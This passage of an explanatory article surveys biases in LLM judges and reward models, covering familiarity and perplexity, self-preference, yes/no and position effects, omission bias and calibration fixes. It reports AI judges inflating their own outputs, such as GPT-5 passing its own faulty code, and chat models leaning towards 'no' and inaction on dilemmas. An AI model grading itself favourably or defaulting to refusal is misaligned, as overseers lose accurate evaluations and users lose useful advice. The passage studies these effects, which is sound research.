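| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | RewardBench mathematics | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

As predicted, the implicit rewards did worse than the scalar heads when the wording changed. They also did worse on similar chat, by over ten points on average, probably because new responses on familiar topics use new words too. Rewording also hurt the scalar heads, which lost almost nine points on the paraphrased and translated responses.

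But the implicit rewards did better than the scalar heads when both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Much of that lead came from RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit rewards scored 73.7 percent and the scalar heads 51.3 percent. On another mathematics test, both scored about 59 percent. Differences in layout between the correct and incorrect solutions in the RewardBench pairs may explain part of the lead. After training on mathematics, the scalar heads scored 98.8 percent on the same pairs and the implicit rewards 51.5 percent.

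The evidence from code is more consistent. The implicit rewards were more accurate, by 83.0 to 75.4 percent after training on chat and by 74.0 to 60.4 percent after training on mathematics. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for this advantage. They also note that accuracy isn't the only measure of a reward. Scalar heads separate good and bad responses more widely relative to the overall spread of their scores, which earlier theoretical work links to faster reinforcement learning.

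The verdict-token models performed similarly to the scalar heads on most of these tests, and they also scored perfectly on the paraphrased statements of agreement. A verdict-token model reads the response as part of its input and predicts the same word, "Yes", for every good one. The words of the response can affect the score only through the hidden state, as with a scalar head, and every label trains the same few rows of the output layer. An implicit reward has to predict the response itself, so each label acts on the particular words in it. Verdict tokens and implicit rewards both keep next-token prediction. The implicit reward is closer to pretraining, but it made less use of what the network had learned about meaning. Whether a label about the friend's novel carries over to new phrasings depends more on the model reading the advice as input than on the task resembling pretraining.

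## Preference for familiar text and for the judge's own output

An implicit reward depends explicitly on how probable a response's words are. A judge model asked about quality isn't supposed to depend on this probability, but its verdict draws on hidden states that also serve to predict the response's words, so their probability may influence the verdict. Scalar heads use similar hidden states and can also overvalue frequent words.

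This influence is partly reasonable, because a garbled sentence is both improbable and bad. It becomes a bias when two responses give equally good advice and the judge favours the one with the more common wording.

### Measuring familiarity

Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity. For a response of *n* tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \ln \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})\Big)$$

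Suppose a reply about the friend's dull novel begins "Be honest but kind", and a model gives the four words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. Their product is 0.02, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.02, or 2.7. This means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely words. If the last word is instead "tender", with a probability of 0.005, the perplexity rises to 8.4, although the advice has hardly changed. Because perplexity averages over tokens, length alone doesn't make a response look less familiar, as it would if the log-probabilities were added up.

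### Early evidence from ratings

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B rate sentences that people had already rated. Some sentences described structured data, and others were grammatical corrections of a writer's text. The models' scores minus the human scores tended to rise with a sentence's log-probability. The correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama on the data descriptions, and 0.43 and 0.21 on the grammar corrections.

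On the data sentences, the bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). A sentence's probability is a reasonable indicator of its fluency but a poor indicator of whether it reports the right data. Ohi and colleagues used the total log-probability, which also falls with length, so some of the correlation could come from judges giving longer sentences lower scores.

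Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in summaries of news articles. They grouped the summaries by the rating that GPT-4 or human experts had given them and averaged the perplexity in each group. These are the averages for ratings of coherence:

| Rating | Summaries rated by GPT-4 | Summaries rated by experts |
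|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

The experts also gave somewhat higher ratings to familiar text, so familiarity and quality are slightly related. For GPT-4, however, the gap in familiarity between summaries rated 2 and those rated 5 was about six times as large. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings when the original article was familiar, although unusual news is no reason to give a summary a lower score. Articles whose summaries it rated lowest for coherence had an average perplexity of 8.32, compared with 6.51 for those it rated highest. The experts' ratings showed no such trend.

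OpenAI didn't make available the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 assign to text, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama's in place of GPT-3.5's, and Stureborg and colleagues used an older OpenAI model's in place of GPT-4's. The results for those two judges therefore concern text that is predictable to language models in general. Neither experiment changed the wording of a text while keeping its content, so some other property of predictable text could explain the results.

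### From familiar text to the judge's own text

A model's own output is usually among the text most familiar to it. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed that this familiarity explains why judges favour their own responses. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' responses, and had eight of the chatbots judge the same pairs.

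GPT-4 agreed with human voters 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other response. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models tested. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave a list, while GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human voter and GPT-3.5 chose the plain list, and GPT-4 chose its own response.

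An unbiased judge could produce much of that difference. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88 percent of these pairs. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 90 of 100 pairs, and a person and a judge each identify the better response 80 percent of the time, independently. The judge then agrees with 78 percent of the votes for GPT-4 but only 38 percent of the votes against it, because many of the votes against it are mistakes. This unbiased judge would score 0.40 for self-preference on Wataoka and colleagues' measure.

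Wataoka and colleagues tested the familiarity explanation on the open models, for which they could compute perplexity. Most of these models chose the lower-perplexity response more often, and four did so more strongly than people. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the models were about as likely to choose a response they had written as one written by another model. The researchers concluded that familiarity is the underlying cause of models' preference for their own responses, but they couldn't run this test on GPT-4, which had the largest bias. One of the four models that favored familiar text more strongly than people, a version of Pythia, underrated its own responses, which the explanation doesn't predict.

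### Better output or a biased judge

A judge may prefer its own response simply because it is better. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two cases by writing the probability that judge A prefers its own response as σ(δ + *b*), where δ is the true difference in quality and *b* is the judge's bias. They estimate what an unbiased judge would say from the verdicts of three other models and subtract:

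$$\text{bias score} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Qwen2.5 72B, for example, slightly underrated its own responses compared with outside judges. It preferred them to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3 percent of comparisons, while the outside judges preferred them in 54.5 percent. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's responses in 50.0 percent, would wrongly suggest self-preference.

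Self-preference also appeared in models with only pretraining. In one comparison, the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B overrated itself by 25.6 percentage points, and the instruction-tuned version by 0.2. Smaller models scored worse, with 41.7 points for a Qwen model of half a billion parameters and 2.1 for one with 14 billion. But the measure also counts poor judgment as self-preference. A weak model whose responses deserve to win 8 percent of comparisons would award itself 50 percent by guessing, which counts as 42 points of bias. Better judgment could therefore explain why larger models showed less bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

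Comparing how several judges rate the same text avoids part of this problem. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models ranked it, and all eight models showed this effect.

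Even this result can be explained without bias. A model that uses the same criteria to write medical answers and to judge them will rank its own answers highly. Calling this a bias requires knowing that the other judges' criteria are better.

### Testing the familiarity explanation

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures self-preference on tasks where a program can check each requirement. These included LiveCodeBench, where code has to pass a set of tests, and IFEval, where a response has to follow instructions such as using no commas. Twelve models judged their own outputs and one another's. Pombal and colleagues looked only at requirements that an output had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own outputs by its average rate for outputs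 of models from other families, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent of its own incorrect LiveCodeBench solutions and about 2 percent of those by unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Strong models tend to make subtler mistakes, which could inflate this ratio. But on tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's. Most other ratios were much smaller, and some were below 1.

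To test the role of familiarity, Pombal and colleagues sorted outputs by their perplexity to the judge, using the nine models with available weights. If familiarity were the only cause, the ratio should be close to 1 among outputs about equally familiar to the judge. They also asked each judge whether it had written each output, and calculated the ratio separately for outputs it did and didn't recognise.

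| Benchmark | Most familiar quarter of outputs | Own output, recognised | Own output, not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria that doctors wrote. It has no answer key, so the majority verdict of five judges served as one.

The code results count against familiarity as a full explanation, though the 95 percent interval for the 1.48 estimate is 1.10 to 2.61. The remaining effect is tiny on HealthBench and absent on IFEval. A quarter of all outputs is also a broad group, so a judge's own outputs could still be the most familiar within it. The other three quarters provide little evidence because they contain few of the judge's own outputs.

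Results differ clearly on code depending on whether the judge recognises the output as its own, but not on IFEval, where the uncertainty ranges overlap. Even for code, recognition may not be the cause. A judge may be more inclined to say it wrote a program if it believes the program is correct, and it may rely on familiarity to guess what it wrote. Shared mistakes could also explain the results. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing the code, it may misread it the same way when checking, and pass the code without recognising it or finding it familiar.

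*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* tests belief about authorship more directly, by changing the label on an identical item. In this 2026 experiment, judges scored their own selections 5.16 on average when the label was true and 4.60 when it falsely credited another source. Familiarity can't explain this difference, because the texts were identical. Without labels, self-preference was no longer significant after controls for selection quality and judge severity. Labels don't always increase self-preference, which fell slightly, by 0.094 positions, when Ansari and colleagues revealed which model had written each medical answer.

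The two explanations have different implications for training. If a judge and a policy come from the same base model, all candidate responses may resemble the judge's own writing. A fixed bonus for the judge's own text would then go to every candidate and cancel out. A preference for familiar wording would instead favour the more predictable candidate each time, so training could push the policy towards stock phrases.

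### Answers in other languages

Comparing languages is another way to test whether judges prefer familiar text, because the same answer can be familiar in English and unfamiliar in Yoruba. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used exam questions that professionals had translated from English into 14 languages. They showed judges a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and one in another language, and told them to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges tended to prefer the English answer whether or not it was correct. When the question was in the other language, some still preferred the English answer, while others preferred the answer in the question's language.

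To compare the perplexity of two answers fairly, without the effect of phrasing, Zhou and colleagues recorded how each judge would naturally phrase a reply, had GPT-4.1 rewrite both answers in that style, and measured perplexity only on the words that differed. For M-Prometheus, a multilingual judge, preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at about −0.3 to −0.4, so familiarity accounted for roughly 9 to 16 percent of the variation in its preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones.

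Adding language to a statistical model that already included perplexity improved its predictions most for languages with little text online, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. This is good evidence that the answer's perplexity doesn't capture the whole bias, but weaker evidence that broader familiarity doesn't, because perplexity can be low even for an unfamiliar language. Language models often split words in rare languages into many short pieces, and the later pieces can be easy to predict even when the model was trained on little text in that language. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in their perplexity measure could make the separate effect of language look too large.

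When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap was larger for subjects such as psychology and business than for mathematics. Questions about values are more like those in psychology and business, so a judge that works well on English moral advice may do much worse on the same advice in Yoruba.

### Correcting the bias

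Ohi and colleagues tried to correct likelihood bias by changing the examples in the judge's prompt. They replaced the usual eight random scored examples with the eight training examples where the judge's errors most closely fitted the bias, each with its human score. For the data sentences, this lowered the bias from 0.17 to 0.02 for Llama but only from 0.38 to 0.32 for GPT-3.5. Agreement with people rose from 0.40 to 0.46 for Llama and from 0.48 to 0.58 for GPT-3.5. The changes were smaller for grammar correction. The method needs human scores to find the errors, so it can't help where people haven't judged similar cases.

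Using a judge from another family removes direct self-preference. Using a different model from the same family isn't enough, since GPT-5 was also about 12 times as likely to pass faulty code from gpt-oss-120b, a model in its own family, as from unrelated models. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2 and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to be certain.

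Judges on a mixed panel still share habits, and a vote can't remove a preference that all of them have. Pombal and colleagues found that the five judges tended to make the same errors, even on tests that every model's code had failed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, regardless of family. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, which may be why one model's probabilities could predict another's errors in the early experiments.

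Explicit criteria reduce self-preference somewhat. On IFEval, it was much stronger when judges compared two responses directly than when they checked requirements or gave a score. But it persisted even when a program could verify the requirements, and it persisted in the medical rankings with and without a rubric. On HealthBench, it was stronger for criteria on themes such as communication and emergency referrals. Telling GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet to reason for longer on IFEval didn't reduce it.

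Chen, Wang and colleagues instead had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both responses in the same "attractive" style, which reduced the bias score of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. This suggests that wording caused much of the preference, whether through familiarity or recognition of style. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker responses, and a smaller gap in quality lowers the score of a judge that partly guesses.

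Rewriting is still a useful check when there is no answer key. Suppose a judge wrote the gentle truth about the friend's novel, another model wrote the white lie, and the judge prefers its own reply. If the preference disappears after a third model rewrites both replies in the same plain style, the wording probably caused it. If it remains, the judge may value honesty, which would also explain why it wrote the truthful reply. A panel of judges that valued kindness more would count this as self-preference, and finding out which advice people would endorse requires asking them.

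## How question wording and answer labels shift a verdict

A judge model gives its verdict as a word or letter, such as "Yes", "No", "A" or "B". The probability of each depends on how the developer phrases the question, even before the model reads the response it is judging. A judge may answer "yes" because it approves, because "yes" is a likely word after such a question, or because the prompt lists "yes" first. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), putting questions in a yes/no format significantly changed models' answers in English, German and Polish.

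### Separating the stance from the pull

Suppose a developer describes the advice to tell the friend that the novel was dull, then asks a model "Do you approve?" The model answers yes with probability 0.8. Asked "Do you oppose?" about the same advice, it answers yes with probability 0.6. The first answer suggests approval and the second suggests opposition.

The log-odds of "yes" are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, for the first question and ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for the second. Let *t* be the model's stance in favour of the advice, which makes "yes" more likely in the first question and less likely in the second. Let *b* be a pull towards "yes" that is the same in both. Then

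$$t + b = 1.39, \qquad -t + b = 0.41$$

Half the difference gives a stance of 0.49, and half the sum gives a pull towards "yes" of 0.90, almost twice as large. Without the pull, the model would approve the advice with probability σ(0.49), or 0.62, which is mild approval.

The pull toward "yes" can have several sources. If the prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", then "yes" is also the first option. Suppose changing this to "Answer no or yes" lowers the pull from 0.90 to 0.30. Half the difference, 0.30, comes from the position, and the remaining 0.60 comes either from the word "yes" or from a tendency to affirm whatever the question proposes. To tell these two apart, the developer can use arbitrary labels, such as K for approval and M for disapproval, and then swap their meanings. A tendency to affirm would favor whichever label meant approval, both before and after the swap.

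### The order of the responses

The order of two responses can also change a judge's verdict on which is better. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports tests in which judges compared pairs of news summaries and saw each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave order-dependent verdicts in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no overall preference for either position, but the order affected its verdict in 142 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 68 of these and whichever came first in 38.

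*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measures how far the first response's share of wins is from one half for 21 judges. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Averages like this can hide the effect of order, because a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others could score zero.

Larger models and models that reason at length are generally less sensitive to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found the worst bias in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost none in models that wrote long reasoning before answering. It also found that using each option label equally often in the prompt's worked examples, a natural precaution against the bias, sometimes made it worse.

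Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral verdicts were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up. Constitutional AI derived its preference labels from answer letters like these.

### Answering no and doing nothing

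People tend to judge harm caused by acting more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that this bias was stronger in language models than in people. They compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, then repeated the tests with new participants and with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

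404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports some results for the four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1). In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models did the same when it required action, but chose it 99.25 percent of the time when it required only carrying on as before. A test that used only questions where the altruistic option required no action would have made the models look almost perfectly altruistic.

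Most of the models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no". In one example, someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call and help, and "no" again when asked whether to stay on the call. On the Reddit dilemmas, the gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 for the models.

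In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested omission bias on 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, which is badly injured and suffering. In the first version, a friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is "Will you have your friend euthanize the deer?" In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether the driver will stop them. A model with a consistent view of what should happen to the deer answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. The table gives percentages of pairs.

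| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 0.9 | 44.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8 | 4.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1 | 5.0 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0 | 4.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3 | 22.7 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.5 | 81.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 73.4 |

Larger models did better within each family. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely answered "no" to both questions, but it often answered "yes" to both, which is just as inconsistent. The rates apply to contested dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which a model reached different verdicts when it argued from different ethical theories. The eight models in their main test answered "no" to both questions on 30 percent of these cases, compared with 17 percent of randomly chosen ones.

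In this design, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model biased against intervening and a model biased towards the word "no" would get the same score. Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where doing nothing means answering "yes", would distinguish the two biases.

Reasoning helped or hurt depending on when the model committed to an answer. Step-by-step reasoning before the answer lowered the average rate of "no" to both from 30.0 to 14.0 percent, but only about half of that reduction became consistent answers. The rest became "yes" to both. Asking for a tentative answer and then the best argument against it raised the rate to 40.4 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that a model that has already chosen inaction then rationalises it. Stating a moral principle first lowered the average to 20.7 percent, though it raised the rate for Llama 3.1 8B from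 49.1 to 89.6 percent.

### Biases that a reversed question misses

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated the sources of this bias in newer models. Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas. Varying the amount of reasoning produced 23 model configurations, and the experiment ran 1.35 million trials. It used every combination of question direction, answer order and answer labels, and also measured each model's stance on a graded scale without a yes/no answer.

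The usual check for bias only reverses the question and compares how often a model makes the same choice when that choice requires "yes" and when it requires "no". In the friend's novel example, the model supports the honest advice with probability 0.8 when that means answering "yes" and 0.4 when it means answering "no", so its apparent bias is 0.4.

The largest apparent biases were almost entirely surface effects of the answer word and its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased towards "no" when it answered without reasoning, and reasoning brought its apparent bias 0.70 closer to zero. Reasoning reduced the apparent bias by 0.31 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 0.28 for Claude Opus 5.

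Several of the newest models showed the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna's apparent bias was only −0.08, close to neutral, but with arbitrary labels it showed an attachment of 0.42 to one kind of verdict, whichever label stood for it. In an ordinary yes/no question, biases toward a verdict, a word and a position all affect the same answer, so they can cancel out. More reasoning lowered Luna's attachment to 0.32 and then 0.22, while its apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09. A developer who only reversed the question would have missed both the attachment and its decline.

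A model can also look unbiased because it has firm opinions on the test questions. Huang models the probability of a choice as

$$P = \sigma\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

Here θ is the model's stance on the graded scale and *m* is the pull, which Huang adds when the choice requires "yes" and subtracts when it requires "no". A small *s* means the model is decisive. The earlier example has θ/*s* = 0.49 and *m*/*s* = 0.90. If θ/*s* rises to 4 and *m*/*s* stays the same, the two probabilities become 0.993 and 0.957, and the apparent bias shrinks from 0.4 to less than 0.04. The pull hasn't weakened, so the apparent bias would grow again on a harder question.

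This distinction matters for models with apparent biases near zero. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull, so it was robust. Gemini 3 Flash was nearly undecided on only three, and the fit suggests a strong pull towards "no" and a weaker one towards whichever answer came first. Claude Opus 5 with maximum reasoning was so decisive that the experiment could not determine the size of its pull.

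Asking for more reasoning is an unreliable remedy, partly because models don't always reason when asked. At a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5 percent of calls. At its maximum setting, the effect of position almost disappeared, but the effect of the answer word remained.

Huang also let the models say in their own words what they would do, and had judges from two other model families classify the answers. One judge came from the same provider as some of the models. Both judges agreed that about 97.5 percent of the answers committed to a course of action, and they never assigned opposite choices to any of these answers. The resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the graded scale. Stances calculated from the full set of yes/no versions did equally well, so developers can still use verdict tokens if they ask the question in enough forms.

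The twenty dilemmas are familiar and may have appeared in the models' training data, and changing the stories might matter as much as changing the questions. The calculation also treats "approve" and "oppose" as exact opposites, but someone who thinks the user should decide what to tell the friend might do neither.

### Ratings that cluster and scores that follow one another

Asking for a score replaces the two verdict tokens with many number tokens, and models are biased toward some of these too. Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100. Most scores fell between 70 and 100, and very few between 1 and 60. Scores peaked at round numbers, with 90 and 95 far more common than 92. A finer scale therefore adds less information than it seems to. GPT-4's ratings correlated best with experts' ratings when it used a scale of 1 to 10. The average correlation was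 0.43, compared with 0.38 for 1 to 100 and 0.34 for 1 to 5.

A second problem arises when the judge gives several scores in one response. GPT-4 rated each summary's coherence and then its consistency with the facts of the article. Its two scores had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts. The model predicts each score from text that includes the previous one, so the first score anchors those that follow. GPT-3.5's coherence ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' when coherence came first and 0.37 when it came last.

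Anchoring could hide the conflict a developer most wants to see, such as one between honesty and kindness. If a judge rates a reply about the novel for honesty and then for kindness, a high honesty score may raise the kindness score, making a blunt reply look kind. Asking for each score in a separate prompt prevents this but takes more computation.

### Corrections and their assumptions

Developers can correct for many of these effects without retraining the model. Each method relies on a different assumption.

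| Correction | What it removes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the log-odds for an empty input | The pull that exists without content | A fair judge would be undecided about an empty input |
| Subtract the average log-odds over many questions | The average pull on those questions | Each answer is right equally often |
| Swap the order and average | The effect of position | Position has the same effect in both orders |
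| Reverse the question and halve the difference in log-odds | Any constant pull towards "yes" or "no" | The two questions are exact opposites |
| Average over several sets of labels | Preferences for particular words or letters | Those preferences cancel across the sets |

The first method comes from *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which tested GPT-2 and GPT-3. Each prompt contained a few labelled film reviews and then a new one to classify. Reordering four examples could change accuracy from 54 to 93 percent, because the model was biased towards labels that were frequent or appeared late in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured this bias by replacing the new review with "N/A", to which GPT-3 assigned a 0.618 probability of being positive. They then divided each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A". A review with a raw probability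 of 0.60 for "Positive" is then narrowly classified as negative, because 0.60/0.618 is less than 0.40/0.382. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

However, an empty input can have a correct answer. *LAMPO* (2024) points out that "N/A" is "non-hate" when the task is to detect hate speech. Many value judgments are similar. If a developer asks "Is this action wrong?" and describes no action, "no" is a sensible answer, and subtracting the model's preference for it would make every real action look worse. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives an example where the question and answer are both "N/A", so the model may reasonably see them as matching. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) proposes averaging over many samples of random words from the test data instead. This captures the task's vocabulary, but it still assumes that a fair judge would be undecided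 about gibberish.

Averaging over real questions works better in many cases. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) used 100 questions with known answers, divided equally among the options. On a yes/no reading test, this raised the accuracy of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0 to 87.9 percent. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.6 percent without correction, so a bias towards one answer had hidden most of what the pretrained model could do. But the corrections rarely transferred. Only about 10 percent still worked well with another model from the same family or another prompt, and 22 percent with another dataset, so developers usually need to measure the bias again when any of these changes.

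A balanced set of moral questions is hard to collect because nobody knows what share of them deserve a "yes". Pairing every question with its reverse solves this, because the two should have opposite answers. The pairs must be worded carefully, but they don't need an answer key.

A constant pull toward "Yes" does little harm in a reward model that scores each response by the log-odds of "Yes" to the same question. A pull of 0.90 raises both responses' scores equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. The pull matters more if the reward is the probability of "Yes", because converting high log-odds to probabilities compresses the differences between them. Omission bias, a preference for inaction, doesn't cancel in either case, because it depends on what the response recommends. A judge with this bias will reward the reply that tells the user to say nothing about the novel, and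 a policy trained on its scores can learn to recommend silence.

### Pretraining or later tuning

Only biases that come from the pretraining text belong to the pretraining prior. The clearest case is the preference for common words. When GPT-3, which had no chat training, sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent categories, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found that the model tended to choose a category more often when its name was more common on the web (a correlation of 0.67).

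A language model's bias towards "yes" or "no" can depend on the kind of question. In *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, Bhatt and Ivanova compared eight pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on factual questions and found that the tuned versions were less biased on average. When the prompt contained only the question, all four model families leaned towards "yes" on questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, but three of them leaned towards "no" on questions about a short description. The frequency of "yes" in the corpus therefore can't be the whole explanation. Subtracting the probabilities of "yes" and "no" at the start of a text to correct the bias overcorrected badly, and in one test it reversed the average bias without shrinking it.

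*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues compared how three versions of Llama 3.1 responded to moral dilemmas. The chat version had strong biases towards inaction and towards answering "no". The version with only pretraining did not, and neither did Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Fine-tuning alone is therefore not enough to produce the biases, and the content of the chat training is the more likely cause. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, attributes them to what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot.

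The two findings can both be true. Instruction tuning may teach a model to base factual answers on the question, which reduces the influence of the answer words, while also teaching it to be cautious about endorsing conduct. But the moral comparison covers only one model family, and Huang and Lee and colleagues tested only finished models, so the origin of the biases they found is unknown. The origin of the models' habits on rating scales is also unknown. Stureborg and colleagues note that school grades also make little use of the range below 60, which suggests that models learned the habit from human text, but both of the judges they tested had been trained for chat.

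Where a bias comes from affects which model a developer should choose as a judge. A reward model built from a pretrained model may avoid a reluctance to act that chat training introduced, but it would probably need more correction for its preferences among answer words. Developers can make that correction by also asking each question in reverse, without deciding in advance which moral answers are right.

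## Values that reward models inherit from their base model

Verdict tokens are biased towards "yes" and sensitive to wording. A scalar head avoids the biases among answer words, but reward models that use one also differ in their values depending on their base model.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Llama 3 have about 128,000 tokens and those built on Gemma 2 have about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. Scoring them all is certain to find a model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which ordinary tests can miss because they cover only the responses that someone thought to write.

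Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but one was built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", followed by words such as "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, with "LOVE" close behind and "opportunity" and "discovery" further down. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to broken pieces of code.

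Not every oddity in the scores comes from pretraining. Both models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. When Christian and colleagues searched for slightly longer answers with the Gemma-based model, "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". If the model had only rated the group negatively, it would have given "Jews" a high score as the worst thing, so it seems to penalise any mention of the group. The researchers suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the rejected responses of safety data. If so, the model learned this penalty from the preference labels.

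Reward models' preference for common words is more likely to be inherited. In all ten models, common English words scored higher than rare ones as answers to "the best thing ever", and seven models showed the same pattern for "the worst thing ever". Positive words are more common in English, so Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive each word was. With this control, the effect was clear in only two models for "best" but in eight for "worst". They suspect that the base model's word probabilities influence the reward. Common words may also be slightly better answers, since more readers understand them.

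The reward models' rankings differed a good deal from people's. Christian and colleagues compared the models' rankings with 1.8 million choices from a website where visitors pick between things, people and concepts taken from Wikipedia. On average, a reward model ordered two items the same way as the visitors about 65 percent of the time, and two reward models agreed with each other about 78 percent of the time. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. The visitors aren't a representative sample, so these differences don't show that the models are wrong.

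This first study gave only weak evidence that the base model explained the differences between reward models. When the analysis controlled for each model's position on the RewardBench leaderboard, the effect of the base model was small and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. But three of the four Gemma-based models were at the top of that leaderboard, so the analysis could hardly separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard position.

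### Agency and communion

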